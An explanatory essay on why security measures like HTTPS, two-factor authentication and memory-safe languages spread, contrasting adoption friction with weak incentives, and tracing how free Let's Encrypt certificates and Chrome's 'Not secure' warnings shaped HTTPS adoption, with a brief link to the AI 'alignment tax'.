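# Lowering the cost of adoption before making safety measures mandatory: HTTPS, two-factor authentication, memory-safe languages and AI

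## What friction is, and how to tell it from weak incentives

Many computer security measures began as options and later became hard to refuse. For years websites could do without HTTPS, the encrypted and authenticated version of the protocol that carries web pages, but browsers now warn visitors about sites that lack it. Some online services require two-factor authentication (2FA), which adds a second proof, such as a code or a security key, to the password. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust, which prevent errors like reading past the end of a buffer, have partly made the same shift.

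The question is whether someone had to make these measures easier to adopt before anyone could make them mandatory. The answer also matters for AI safety measures that companies still adopt unevenly, such as ways for an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, like visiting websites) to prove its identity. A measure can fail to spread because it is too difficult or expensive to adopt (friction) or because adopters gain too little from it (weak incentives). Both lead to low adoption, so they look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. Better tools do little for a measure nobody wants, and penalties are harsh on people who would gladly adopt a measure if it were easier to install.

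Smoke alarms in a block of rented flats are enough to fix the vocabulary.

- Friction is everything a measure costs whoever adopts it: money, time, skill and lost usefulness. A tenant pays for the alarm, spends an hour with a drill and puts up with the noise whenever the toast burns.
- Incentive is what an adopter gains by adopting, or loses by not adopting, leaving friction aside. The tenant gains a better chance of getting out of a fire.
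- A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it. If every flat comes with an alarm on the ceiling, most tenants will have one without deciding anything.
- A mandate is a rule, from a platform or from a law, that removes the choice or attaches a penalty to refusing, such as a clause in the lease.
- A penalty is any loss that somebody imposes on non-adopters. The tenant might forfeit a deposit; a software user might see a warning, lose a feature or find an account blocked.
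- A gatekeeper is a party able to penalise non-adopters. Here it is the landlord. Online it may be a browser maker, a payment network or a regulator.
- The adoption threshold is the share of adopters above which a gatekeeper finds it bearable to penalise the rest. No landlord wants to evict half the building, but two holdouts are another matter.

### Why people adopt too little security

A tenant's alarm also protects the neighbours, who pay nothing for it. Economists call such a side effect on third parties an externality. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared connecting an insecure PC to the internet with burning coal in 2000, because a person who does either bears only part of the resulting cost. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), repeats the economist Hal Varian's guess that computer owners might happily spend $100 on software that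 protects them from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using their machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

Cash machines provide stronger evidence. Anderson reports that in the United States, a bank had to show that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed, while American banks suffered much less fraud. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liability, because countries differ in many other ways. But the European banks were spending more on security than the American ones, which is evidence against the idea that they couldn't afford protection.

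Friction for one party can also weaken another's incentive. A company that sells an operating system needs outside developers to write programs for it, and compulsory security makes those developers' work harder. According to Anderson, this gave platform makers a sound commercial reason to ship products like Windows 95 with little security.

Another obstacle is that some measures are worth adopting only once many others have adopted them. Ozment and Schechter (2006) model this in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. Let x be the share of users who have adopted, B(x) the benefit to each adopter and c the fixed cost of adopting. Users adopt when B(x) > c. Since B grows with x, the cost can exceed the benefit at low x, and then nobody adopts, even where everyone would gain if all adopted together. This is the bootstrapping problem, and the share at which B(x) overtakes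 c is the tipping point.

How much a lower adoption cost helps depends on the shape of the benefit curve, B. Ozment and Schechter use a curve with diminishing returns, B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1 and M is the benefit at full adoption. The tipping point is then x = (e^c − 1)/(e^M − 1), where c is the adoption cost. With illustrative values of M = 5 and c = 3, the tipping point is 13%, and halving the cost lowers it to about 2%. If the benefit instead rose in a straight line from 0 to 5, halving the cost would only halve the tipping point, from 60% to 30%.

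Partial adoption is the biggest problem for authentication, which lets a recipient check who sent a message. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. If only some honest people sign their mail, Bob can't tell whether this one is a forgery. He can accept unsigned mail, in which case signatures help him little, or reject it and lose touch with everyone who doesn't sign. HTTPS had similar trouble in 2006. A site had to buy a certificate, which confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to the site, for between $20 and almost $1,000. Visa and Mastercard required HTTPS of online merchants, yet Ozment and Schechter report fewer than 300,000 certificates in total, compared with 40 million registered .com names. The card companies' rule got merchants and banks to adopt HTTPS, but adoption stalled beyond them. SSH, a secure way to control a distant computer, spread far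 more easily. It kept nearly the same commands as the tools it replaced, and an organisation got almost the full benefit by switching only its own machines.

Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, simulated this kind of feedback for BGP, the protocol networks use to tell one another where to send traffic. Each simulated network adopted a secure version if its immediate gain in security exceeded a cost that was the same for all. In one run, which started with the 25 best-connected networks as adopters, adoption became complete when the cost was below 0.023 and stayed very low when it was above. A cost of 0.023 is equivalent to a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the chance that an attacker cannot divert a given bit of traffic. The best-connected networks could set off full adoption at a higher cost than groups of government or university networks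 with ten times as many members. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their scale doesn't translate into dollars. But the threshold effect carries over, so a modest reduction in cost may achieve almost nothing or almost everything, depending on whether it crosses the threshold.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ordinary users who ignore security advice are weighing its costs and benefits correctly. Phishing losses in the United States were $60 million a year across 180 million online adults, or 33 cents each. That is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage, so advice on spotting fake web addresses costs more than it can save if following it takes longer than that each year. Banks also refund most of the losses. If every online adult spent a minute a day on security, the time would cost $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. The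 $60 million already reflects whatever precautions people take, so losses could climb if everyone dropped them, but they would have to grow about 265-fold to match that cost.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested this way of thinking with a simulated bank account. Participants chose whether to use 2FA, knowing the risk of losing money and the benefit on offer, and the experiment put a price on the time it took. More than half chose the option that paid best, and people did so more often when the risk was higher. Past behaviour and knowledge of costs were the strongest predictors of what people chose, and awareness of risk was a weaker one. Cost and benefit therefore explain much of the behaviour, but a large minority chose against their own interest even though they knew the risks.

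### What can shift the balance

Ozment and Schechter list six ways out of a bootstrapping problem. Five raise the benefit of adoption: a mandate for everyone, a mandate for some, bundling the measure with something people already want, designing it to benefit a single organisation that adopts it alone, and getting a group to adopt it together. The sixth, a subsidy, lowers the cost. A mandate adds a "compliance benefit", the benefit of avoiding a fine. This must exceed the whole cost of adoption for a first adopter who gains nothing else. Whoever imposes the mandate must either fund compliance or face resistance from those whose costs outweigh their benefits.

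The Internet Architecture Board's *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) sorts the levers in much the same way: add incentives, cut costs, or impose costs on those who don't switch. Benefits should outweigh costs for each party separately, because a company that loses by switching won't do it just because the internet as a whole gains. Competition makes this harder, because a company that switches first and breaks something for a few customers may lose them to a rival that waited. On World IPv6 Day, competing companies reduced that risk by trying out IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system IPv4, at the same time.

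AI safety researchers call friction in their field the "alignment tax". The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance that comes with making sure an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it pursues the goals its makers intend), compared with building an unaligned one. The researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding the will to pay the tax, which corresponds to strengthening the incentive, and making the tax smaller, which corresponds to cutting the friction.

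### An illustration in numbers

A toy model with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. A site adopts a measure if its benefit plus any penalty for refusing is at least its cost. Costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 across sites, while the benefit is 35 for every site. A gatekeeper penalises sites that refuse, but only once 65% of sites have adopted.

At the start, the 35% of sites with a cost of 35 or less adopt. This is below the threshold, so the gatekeeper does nothing and adoption stays at 35%. Halving every site's cost makes costs run from 0 to 50, so the benefit of 35 now covers the cost for 70% of sites, which is past the threshold. The gatekeeper then imposes a penalty worth 15. Since 35 + 15 = 50, even the site with the highest cost adopts.

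| Case | Highest cost | Benefit | Adopt without penalty | Penalty | Adopt in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 35 | 35% | none | 35% |
| Costs halved | 50 | 35 | 70% | 15 | 100% |
| Costs halved, low benefit | 50 | 5 | 10% | none | 10% |
| Regulator ignores the threshold | 100 | 35 | 35% | 65 | 100% |

When the benefit is only 5, halving the costs raises adoption from 5% to 10%, and the gatekeeper never acts. Cheaper tools alone could still bring adoption to the threshold, but they would have to cut costs by 92%, compared with 46% when the benefit is 35. In practice, then, adoption stalls here because the incentive is weak.

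The regulator's case shows that a mandate can work without low friction. A penalty of 65 brings everyone in at the old costs, because 35 + 65 = 100. But it forces in 65% of sites, which pay an average of 67.5 for a benefit of 35 and so lose 32.5 each on average. After the price cut, the gatekeeper forces in only 30% of sites, and they lose an average of 7.5 each. These losses put a size on the resistance Ozment and Schechter warn about. They suggest why a browser maker, whose users can leave for a rival, might wait for costs to fall when a government need not. A government mandate may even lower costs by guaranteeing toolmakers a market. That possibility matters for Europe's two-factor rule for card payments, which came before the tools were ready.

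The model is highly simplified. It holds the benefit fixed, but a benefit that grew with adoption would produce sharper jumps, as in the BGP simulation. The 65% figure is an assumption, and real gatekeepers, such as Chrome's developers, decide for themselves when to act.

### Three tests

Real costs and benefits seldom come with numbers, so telling friction from weak incentives takes indirect evidence. Three questions help.

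Friction plays some part if the holdouts would adopt the measure when it took no money, time or skill and involved no loss of usefulness. If they still wouldn't adopt it, they lack an incentive, and better tools won't supply one. But even if they would, a realistic reduction in cost may not be enough. In the toy model, even a benefit of 5 leads every site to adopt at zero cost, and nobody gets real costs down to zero.

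If friction is what holds adoption back, adoption should jump when it gets easier, even if nobody adds a penalty. Thaler gives the example of Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which lets routers signal that a link is congested without dropping data. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept ECN by default whenever a client asked for it. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 30% in 2012 and 65% in late 2014, without any penalties. The default took care of only one easy step, though, because ECN helps no one until clients and routers also take part.

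The regional registries that hand out internet addresses cut their fees for IPv6 and in some cases offered training, but Thaler finds little to suggest that this had a significant effect. Internet providers had IPv4, which worked, and gained nothing by moving alone. Deployment picked up markedly only a few years after IPv4 addresses ran out in several regions. There was friction too, as companies in surveys named a lack of training and vendor support alongside the lack of a business case. Registry fees were only one part of the cost of switching, and if the cuts were small, their failure is weak evidence that friction didn't matter.

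Measuring the jump in percentage points is also safer than measuring it as a ratio. Halving costs doubles adoption in the toy model whether the benefit is 35 or 5, but only the first case, a gain of 35 points rather than 5, takes adoption past the threshold. A penalty that a gatekeeper has announced for next year also makes the test unreliable, because people may be adopting to avoid it.

If parties who can already adopt a measure with little money or effort still refuse it, friction is unlikely to be what stops them. Almost anyone could afford Varian's $1 program, for example, but the benefit goes to Amazon. This test can mislead when outsiders overlook some of the effort involved. Herley's users could get the advice on web addresses for free, but rejected it because of the time it took. Habit can mislead as well. Past behaviour weighed heavily in the choices that Redmiles and colleagues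 observed, so some people who refuse an easy measure may just be carrying on as before. A new default could get them to adopt it without changing what they gain from it.

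## HTTPS up to 2018: free certificates, then browser warnings

The dates in the history of HTTPS are clear enough to check whether adoption has to get cheaper before penalties can work. In 2006, few sites other than those of merchants and banks used HTTPS. As late as 2015, 55–70% of browser page loads still used plain HTTP, according to the paper *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). That December, Let's Encrypt, a new certificate authority (CA, an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates), began giving certificates to the public for free.

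Google's Chrome browser started labelling some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in January 2017 and extended the label to all of them in July 2018. *Looking Forward to 2019* (Aas, 2018) put the encrypted share of Firefox page loads at 77% by the end of 2018. This order of events is consistent with the theory that adoption must become easier first, but doesn't prove it, because website owners had several other new reasons to switch in the same years.

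### What HTTPS protects

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) explains that HTTPS prevents the networks between a browser and a website from reading the traffic, altering it or posing as the site. Those networks can still see which site a visitor connects to, and HTTPS doesn't fix security holes in the site's own code. An ordinary certificate doesn't show that a site is honest either, and by some measures more than half of phishing sites had HTTPS by 2019.

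By 2014, network operators commonly interfered with web traffic. Palmer (2014), *Proposal*, set out the Chrome security team's case for warning people about HTTP. Its examples included Comcast, which inserted its own advertisements into pages that people read over its Wi-Fi, and Verizon, which tracked its mobile customers with a "perma-cookie".

HTTPS mostly protects a site's visitors. "We're here to protect the people who visit your website, not you," Josh Aas, who runs the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, told the magazine Increment in 2018. A shop that leaks card numbers loses customers, but someone with a page of cake recipes loses almost nothing when a stranger sees who reads it. The externality problem therefore kept the incentive to adopt HTTPS weak for most small sites.

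### What adoption took in 2015

In mid-2015 the five largest CAs that charged for certificates asked an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate. Prices ranged from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, even though browsers treated the basic certificates identically. Increment gives $20 to $100 as the usual price, so a careful shopper paid well under the average. But the cost rose quickly for anyone with several domains. In Increment's example, HTTPS added $200 to $1,000 a year to the $100 it cost to renew ten domains.

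The work of getting a certificate was often a bigger burden than the price. An administrator had to choose among confusing products, generate a secret key, send the CA a signing request, prove control of the domain, wait (sometimes for days) and then configure the server with unfamiliar commands. Usability studies found that installation alone would often take more than an hour. The administrator had to repeat the process every year or so, when the certificate expired. About 20% of certificates weren't renewed in time, and visitors to those sites could see a browser warning. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and that about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors couldn't reach the site.

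A CA called StartCom had been offering free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to revoke them, which became a problem when a serious bug called Heartbleed forced many sites to revoke theirs. If price had been the only obstacle, hobby sites could already have moved to HTTPS.

Free certificates didn't remove every obstacle to adopting HTTPS. *Why Isn't My Web Site Encrypted?* (2010) describes its writer's trouble with the links in the site's news feed, wish to keep every old link working, and uncertainty about which CAs feed-reading programs trusted. Browsers also stop an encrypted page from loading scripts or embedded frames over plain HTTP, so turning on HTTPS could break a page with an old embedded video. Monica Chew, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pointed out in a 2014 message to the Chrome team that the *New York Times* site was sending HTTPS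 visitors back to HTTP to avoid mixed-content warnings.

### How Let's Encrypt works

Let's Encrypt began as two projects, one run by the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the other by Mozilla. They merged in May 2013 under a new nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). Mozilla, the EFF, Cisco and Akamai were the first funders, and Google's Chrome division later became a sponsor. Mozilla and Google therefore helped make HTTPS cheaper to adopt before their browsers penalised sites that didn't use it. In Ozment and Schechter's terms, they subsidised adoption and then raised its benefit.

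The service runs on a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), by which a server obtains a certificate with no human step. Software on the website's server, called the client, does the following:

1. The client registers a public key with the CA. This key serves as its account.
2. It sends an order that lists the domain names the certificate should cover.
3. For each name, the CA sends back a random token and a list of challenges, which are ways of proving control of the domain.
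4. The client usually picks the HTTP challenge. It puts the token in a file at a set address on the website and tells the CA that the file is ready.
5. The CA fetches the file over the web. Only someone who controls the site should be able to put it there.
6. The client sends a signing request, and the CA issues the certificate.

ACME has no separate procedure for renewal, so the client requests a new certificate. In the summer of 2019, 86% of successful challenges used the file method. Another 13% used a token placed in the domain's records in DNS, the directory that translates names into internet addresses. Certbot, the EFF's client, also installs the certificate by editing the server's configuration files, a task that used to confuse administrators.

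Let's Encrypt certificates last 90 days, while other certificate authorities traditionally offered a year or more. The short life pushes site owners to automate renewal but leaves enough time for those who have to renew by hand. It also limits the damage from a stolen key, which matters because some browsers don't check whether a certificate has been revoked. The policy seems to have kept renewals on schedule. In early 2019, 2.2% of popular sites with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving expired ones, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

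An attacker who can redirect traffic between the CA and a website can pass the automated challenge and get a certificate for that site's domain. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one type of challenge also let customers on many shared servers get certificates for each other's sites. Let's Encrypt disabled that type of challenge at once and eventually replaced it.

Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other. A CA that issues millions of free certificates can't pay staff to check each one. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, and by January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates. Charging for certificates also makes automation harder. A hosting company can request a certificate for every customer with a few lines of code, but less easily if it has to pay for each one. Even on a single site, an expired credit card can stop a renewal.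 StartCom had offered free certificates and other CAs had automated some of the work, but according to Aas and colleagues no CA had tried to combine the two.

The founders also had to avoid the bootstrapping problem. DANE, a rival way of authenticating websites that was published in 2012, needed browsers to change first, and browser makers had no reason to change while no sites used it. Let's Encrypt issued ordinary certificates that every browser could already read. IdenTrust, an established CA, vouched for Let's Encrypt with a cross-signature, so browsers trusted its certificates from the start. ISRG (2025) says that it couldn't have launched the service without IdenTrust. A site that adopted Let's Encrypt got the full benefit of HTTPS immediately, even if few other sites used it.

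### Adoption before and after the launch

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, listed milestones in *HTTPS or bust* (2018) alongside the share of Firefox page loads that used HTTPS. The table includes five of those dates and adds the average monthly gain in that share between them.

| Date | Event | Firefox page loads over HTTPS | Points gained per month since previous date |
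|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google says HTTPS helps a site's search ranking | 31.7% | |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| September 2016 | Google announces the first "Not secure" labels | 44.8% | 0.6 |
| January 2017 | The first labels appear in Chrome | 51.9% | 1.5 |
| February 2018 | Google announces a label for all HTTP pages | 69.7% | 1.5 |

The share rose by 0.5 points a month in the 16 months before the launch and by 1.2 points a month in the 26 months after it. Aas reports a larger speedup in *Milestone* (2017), with the web taking 20 years to reach 40% and then gaining 18 points in 19 months.

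But the pace of HTTPS adoption hardly changed in the first nine months after the launch. It more than doubled only after September 2016, when Google announced that Chrome would label HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. Judging by those dates alone, the threat of a penalty seems to explain the increase better than the fall in price does.

The September figure exaggerates the contrast, because the share had been slightly higher in June, at 45.1%. Felt and colleagues found that HTTPS use dips during holidays, perhaps because people visit fewer work and school sites. Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017 and passed 100 million issued that June. Its growth therefore came at the same time as the labels, and the Firefox series doesn't show how much each contributed.

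Adoption was already rising before 2015. Cloudflare's rough figure for the second half of 2013 is 25%, which implies a gain of 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a month up to August 2014. That is close to, and possibly faster than, the 0.6 points a month during Let's Encrypt's first nine months. But Increment gives about 30% for late 2013, so the early baseline is uncertain. The later figures also have a weakness, because Firefox collected this data only from the 0.7% of users of its standard version who had opted in.

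There was no period when certificates were free and nobody had threatened a penalty, so the effect of free certificates is hard to separate from that of the warnings. The Chrome team proposed its warnings in December 2014, a year before the launch, and Mozilla announced plans to phase out plain HTTP in April 2015. Anyone who adopted a free certificate in 2016 may have been preparing for the warnings.

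### Chrome's thresholds

Browsers warned people about a faulty HTTPS connection, which offered some protection, but not about HTTP, which offered none. People seldom notice that a warning is missing, so in 2014 the Chrome team proposed marking HTTP pages as insecure, in stages.

One option was to tie each stage to adoption. HTTP pages would get a mild "dubious" mark once more than 65% of browsing was secure and a "non-secure" mark above 75%. Above 85%, browsers could stop marking HTTPS pages. The team called this rough proposal a "strawman" and invited debate over the numbers. At the time, about 32% of browsing was secure by the Firefox measure.

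Chromium's page on the plan, *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, lists what Chrome did afterwards. The table compares those steps with the proposal and includes approximate Firefox shares.

| Proposed step | Threshold | What Chrome did | Firefox share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark HTTP as dubious | 65% | Labelled HTTP pages with password or card fields, January 2017 | 52% |
| Mark HTTP as non-secure | 75% | Labelled all HTTP pages, July 2018 | 75% |
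| Leave HTTPS unmarked | 85% | Made the mark for HTTPS pages more neutral, September 2018 | 75–77% |

The middle row is a close match. Before the July release, Cloudflare forecast a share of 74.8% and expected Google's announcement to push it above 75%. Chrome took the other two steps early, but only in part. It first labeled a small set of risky pages, then in October 2017 added HTTP pages where a visitor typed anything, as well as all HTTP pages in its private browsing mode. It didn't show red warnings until October 2018, and then only when a visitor entered data.

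How close the match is also depends on what one counts. The proposal left that open, so its 75% threshold was a rough guide at best. Felt and colleagues measured Chrome on Windows in February 2017. In the United States, HTTPS made up 63% of page loads, 77% if moves within a page were also counted, and 76% of the time people spent looking at websites. For Japan the figures were 36%, 55% and 52%. By two of these measures, American users had passed 75% seventeen months before Chrome labelled every HTTP page, while Japanese users were at least 20 points below it on all three. Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) reported more than 68% on Windows and Android and more than 78% on Macs and Chrome OS.

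But the reasoning behind it did shape the timing. When Google announced the July 2018 label, the Chrome manager Emily Schechter said the team believed HTTPS use would be high enough by then. Chew had wanted to wait until plain HTTP fell below 1% of page views, because people learn to ignore a warning that they see constantly and can do nothing about. She also suggested shaming large sites without HTTPS, lowering their search rankings and making HTTPS cheaper to deploy. Chrome went ahead when about a quarter of page loads were still unencrypted. Engineers at two browser makers looked at similar numbers and disagreed widely, so a gatekeeper's adoption threshold is evidently partly a matter of judgement.

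The 2014 discussion is also direct evidence that cost mattered to the Chrome team. A web developer, Eduardo Robles Elvira, warned that without easy and free certificates the plan would make some site owners angry. Chris Palmer, who had posted the proposal, agreed completely. He pointed to Let's Encrypt, which its founders had announced the month before, along with Cloudflare's free service and the low-cost certificate seller SSLMate. He added that Chrome would weigh its changes "with a close eye on HTTPS adoption". The exchange shows that Chrome's developers were counting on cheaper adoption when they planned the penalty, though not that they would have held back if certificates had stayed expensive.

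### Did free certificates cause the rise?

Other factors also encouraged sites to adopt HTTPS. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting unencrypted traffic in bulk. In 2014 Google made HTTPS a small factor in its search rankings. Browser makers began reserving some features for HTTPS sites, and in April 2016 Chrome stopped letting HTTP pages ask for a visitor's location. The US government also ordered its own sites to switch to HTTPS.

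Cloudflare provided free HTTPS on a large scale before Let's Encrypt did, turning it on for the two million sites on its network in September 2014. The share of Firefox page loads that used HTTPS rose by only half a percentage point in the next eleven weeks, presumably because most of those sites had little traffic.

The same point limits how much of the rise in the Firefox series can be credited to Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues found that among users of Firefox's test version, Firefox Beta, it secured only 3.6% of full handshakes, the opening exchanges in which a browser checks a site's certificate. If handshakes track page loads, that is about 3 points of the 77% encrypted share. The share had risen by 37 points since the launch, so even if all 3 points were new, Let's Encrypt's certificates directly account for less than a tenth of the rise. This estimate is crude, because handshakes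 and page loads differ and test users may browse differently. But it would have to be several times too low for Let's Encrypt to be the main direct cause.

Many of the more popular sites using Let's Encrypt weren't new to HTTPS. Aas and colleagues report that 94,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019 were using Let's Encrypt, and that 75% of them had previously had a certificate from another CA. Let's Encrypt saved those sites money and work but didn't add encryption.

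Their paper also follows about 141,000 sites that were in the top million at every check. Between September 2015 and January 2019, the number of these sites without HTTPS fell from about 62,000 to 20,000. Only about 30,000 of the 141,000 were using Let's Encrypt in January 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the 94,000. Even if all 30,000 were new to HTTPS, more than a quarter of the sites that switched must have ended up with a different CA.

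Let's Encrypt matters far more if one counts sites instead of page loads. By early 2019 it covered 58% of the domain names that had a working HTTPS certificate, and most of the sites using it were new to HTTPS. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among top sites to public demand and to features that only HTTPS sites could use, and the growth among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. This is informed opinion that they didn't test, but it fits the numbers. From April 2016 to February 2017 the share of the million most popular sites that supported HTTPS rose from 30% to 40%, but the share that used it by default was still only 10%.

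Whether Chrome reached its thresholds therefore depended mostly on big sites, many of which could have paid for certificates anyway. Free certificates probably did more to reduce the burden of the warnings on small sites than to help Chrome reach its thresholds. Without free certificates, the owners of millions of small sites would have had to pay to remove the July 2018 warning.

Many of those owners never made a decision about HTTPS. About half the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates got them through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies provide to their customers. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) found that hosting companies drove 68% of Let's Encrypt's growth in its first year, and that three companies accounted for 47% of the domains covered. By 2019 about 200 hosts had built the service into their systems, some as an option and others switched on for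 everyone. The largest hosts in the second group accounted for about a third of Let's Encrypt's domain names.

A host's costs and benefits differ from a site owner's. According to Aertsen, a host might offer HTTPS to stand out from competitors, to satisfy customers who asked for it, or to keep up once HTTPS became a standard part of hosting packages. The strongest reason against offering it to everyone was that a host could reserve it for expensive packages and charge extra. Staff also had to learn how certificates worked, and a forgotten renewal could take a customer's site offline. Free automated certificates removed most of the expense and much of the risk. Once a host had automated the process for one customer, it could extend it to the rest at little extra cost.

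Google gave every blog on its own blogging service, Blogspot, an HTTPS version and removed the setting that had let owners choose (Google, 2016). Owners therefore no longer had to do the step that had once taken an administrator more than an hour. They could still choose whether to redirect visitors from the old HTTP address.

Felt and colleagues predicted in early 2017 that widespread adoption among less popular sites would take five more years unless a tool, hosting service or outreach effort produced a breakthrough. They thought hosts and makers of server software had the best chance of producing one, because they could upgrade many sites at once.

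Browser warnings and free certificates together also helped move individual site owners to HTTPS. In *Meta* (2018), on DSHR's Blog, a blogger wrote that Chrome's plan to "name and shame" HTTP sites had prompted a switch to HTTPS. Google's blogging platform, Blogger, had just made free certificates available for blogs with their own domain names, so switching involved turning on two settings. Even Aas, who had reason to credit Let's Encrypt, told SecurityWeek that more owners had adopted HTTPS as browsers displayed stronger warnings and limited more features to HTTPS sites.

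### The owners of old and hobby sites

Some site owners objected to taking on a burden for a benefit they hadn't asked for. In the 2014 discussion, one asked why a static page about a company should need a certificate, even a free one. Another participant answered that without HTTPS, others could change the page to say bad things about the company, and visitors would never know.

The best-known critic was the blogger Dave Winer. He argued that much of the web consists of unmaintained archives that nobody is there to convert. The Loop's *Google and HTTP* (2018) quotes his complaint that Google was a guest on the web and "guests don't make the rules". He also thought the policy would make it harder for ordinary people to run their own web servers, and Pixel Envy's *In Defence of Surfing the Insecure Web* quotes his prediction that only "super nerds" would be able to put up sites. Just before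 the July 2018 label, Winer wrote that his sites all used HTTP and that he didn't expect this to change, according to Michael Tsai's blog (2018). The same post quotes another blogger, Brent Simmons, who was dreading converting his site.

Downes (2018), in *Google Condemns the Archival Web*, complained that certificates were neither simple nor cheap to get. He thought Let's Encrypt would solve this for him, but he needed a wildcard certificate, which covers all the subdomains of a site, and Let's Encrypt did not offer those until the following month. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, objected that moving pages from http: to https: addresses breaks the links that point to them. He proposed encrypting the connection without changing the address. A site can avoid most broken links by redirecting its old addresses to the new ones, but somebody has to set up the redirects.

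The browser makers replied that HTTP sites would keep working and only the label would change, though a prompt before HTTP connections came later. Palmer also argued that a browser can't tell how sensitive a page is. A simple page may be about someone's health or political beliefs, or it may show pictures of cats, so the browser should report how the page was sent and let the reader decide how much that matters. Google also argued, according to WP Tavern's *Google Chrome Rolls Out "Not Secure" Warning for Plain HTTP Sites*, that intruders can insert advertisements or malicious code into any unencrypted page, including a harmless blog.

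Palmer's answer on embedded content was less convincing. Igor Bukanov, another participant in the 2014 discussion, pointed out that site owners couldn't always fix pages that relied on other people's HTTP material. He suggested letting sites encrypt pages at their existing http: addresses and showing the usual HTTP warning if anything on the page arrived unencrypted, so that turning on encryption would never break a page. Palmer replied, correctly, that a page is effectively insecure if insecure code can run in it, but Bukanov's mixed pages would have carried the warning. Palmer conceded that owners faced a collective action problem, since a site that embeds others' material can't easily switch until they do, and suggested asking those others to offer HTTPS.

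Cheaper certificates couldn't satisfy every critic. Simmons and Downes were worried about time and money, and better tools could help with both. Winer objected to Google's authority over the web as well as to the cost, so he might have refused even a certificate that took no effort. His unattended archives are a harder case, because no owner is there to respond to cheaper certificates or warnings. A hosting company can switch such sites to HTTPS without waiting for anyone, as Google did on blogspot. An old site on a private server has no host to do this, and since July 2018 Chrome has shown its readers a "Not secure" label.

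## HTTPS since 2018: stricter rules for the sites that remain

Growth in HTTPS use slowed about two years after Chrome began labelling every HTTP page "Not secure". Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, put the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome at 95–99% around 2020, with little progress since. Firefox's share levelled off lower, at around 80% worldwide and close to 95% in the United States, according to ISRG. The two browsers have different users, which may explain the gap, but in both, free certificates and the label had evidently produced most of the growth they could.

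### Who was still using HTTP

Most of the remaining HTTP traffic in Chrome went to private sites that only people on the same network can reach, such as home routers, office intranets and test servers. ISRG suspected the same of the Firefox traffic. A certificate for a private site is still hard to get, and a lower price wouldn't help. A CA has to check who controls an address, but 192.168.0.1, a common address for home routers, has no single owner because it refers to a different machine on each network that uses it.

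Excluding private sites raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. On Android and Mac, the share without them is more than 99%. If nearly all visits to private sites use HTTP, those sites account for about 13 of the 16 percentage points of unencrypted traffic on Linux and about 3 of the 5 on Windows. Linux probably stands out because many of its users are developers, who often open test sites on their own machines.

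Friction explains much less about why the remaining public sites still used HTTP, because their owners could get certificates for free. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for the most HTTP visits and found that many of them hadn't paid attention to switching, though it wasn't especially hard. Many of these sites used HTTP only for an address that immediately forwarded visitors to an HTTPS page. Chrome didn't have time to show its label, so nobody complained. But an attacker on the network needs only one such visit to send the visitor somewhere else.

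One group of public sites faced a real obstacle to adopting HTTPS. The maker of a router or printer may host a settings page on the public web that sends commands to the device in the customer's home. The device has no certificate, and browsers stop an HTTPS page from contacting a device over plain HTTP, so the maker had to leave the settings page on HTTP too. Before Google imposed the next penalty, it added a permission to Chrome that lets an HTTPS page reach local devices if the user agrees.

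### Asking before the first connection

Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users for permission before first connecting to a public site without HTTPS. The browser tries HTTPS first. If that fails, it shows a warning that attackers could see or change the traffic, and lets the user continue or go back. Chrome doesn't ask again about sites the user visits regularly, and anyone can turn the prompt off. Private sites are exempt because their owners can't easily adopt HTTPS and only an attacker on the same local network can exploit them.

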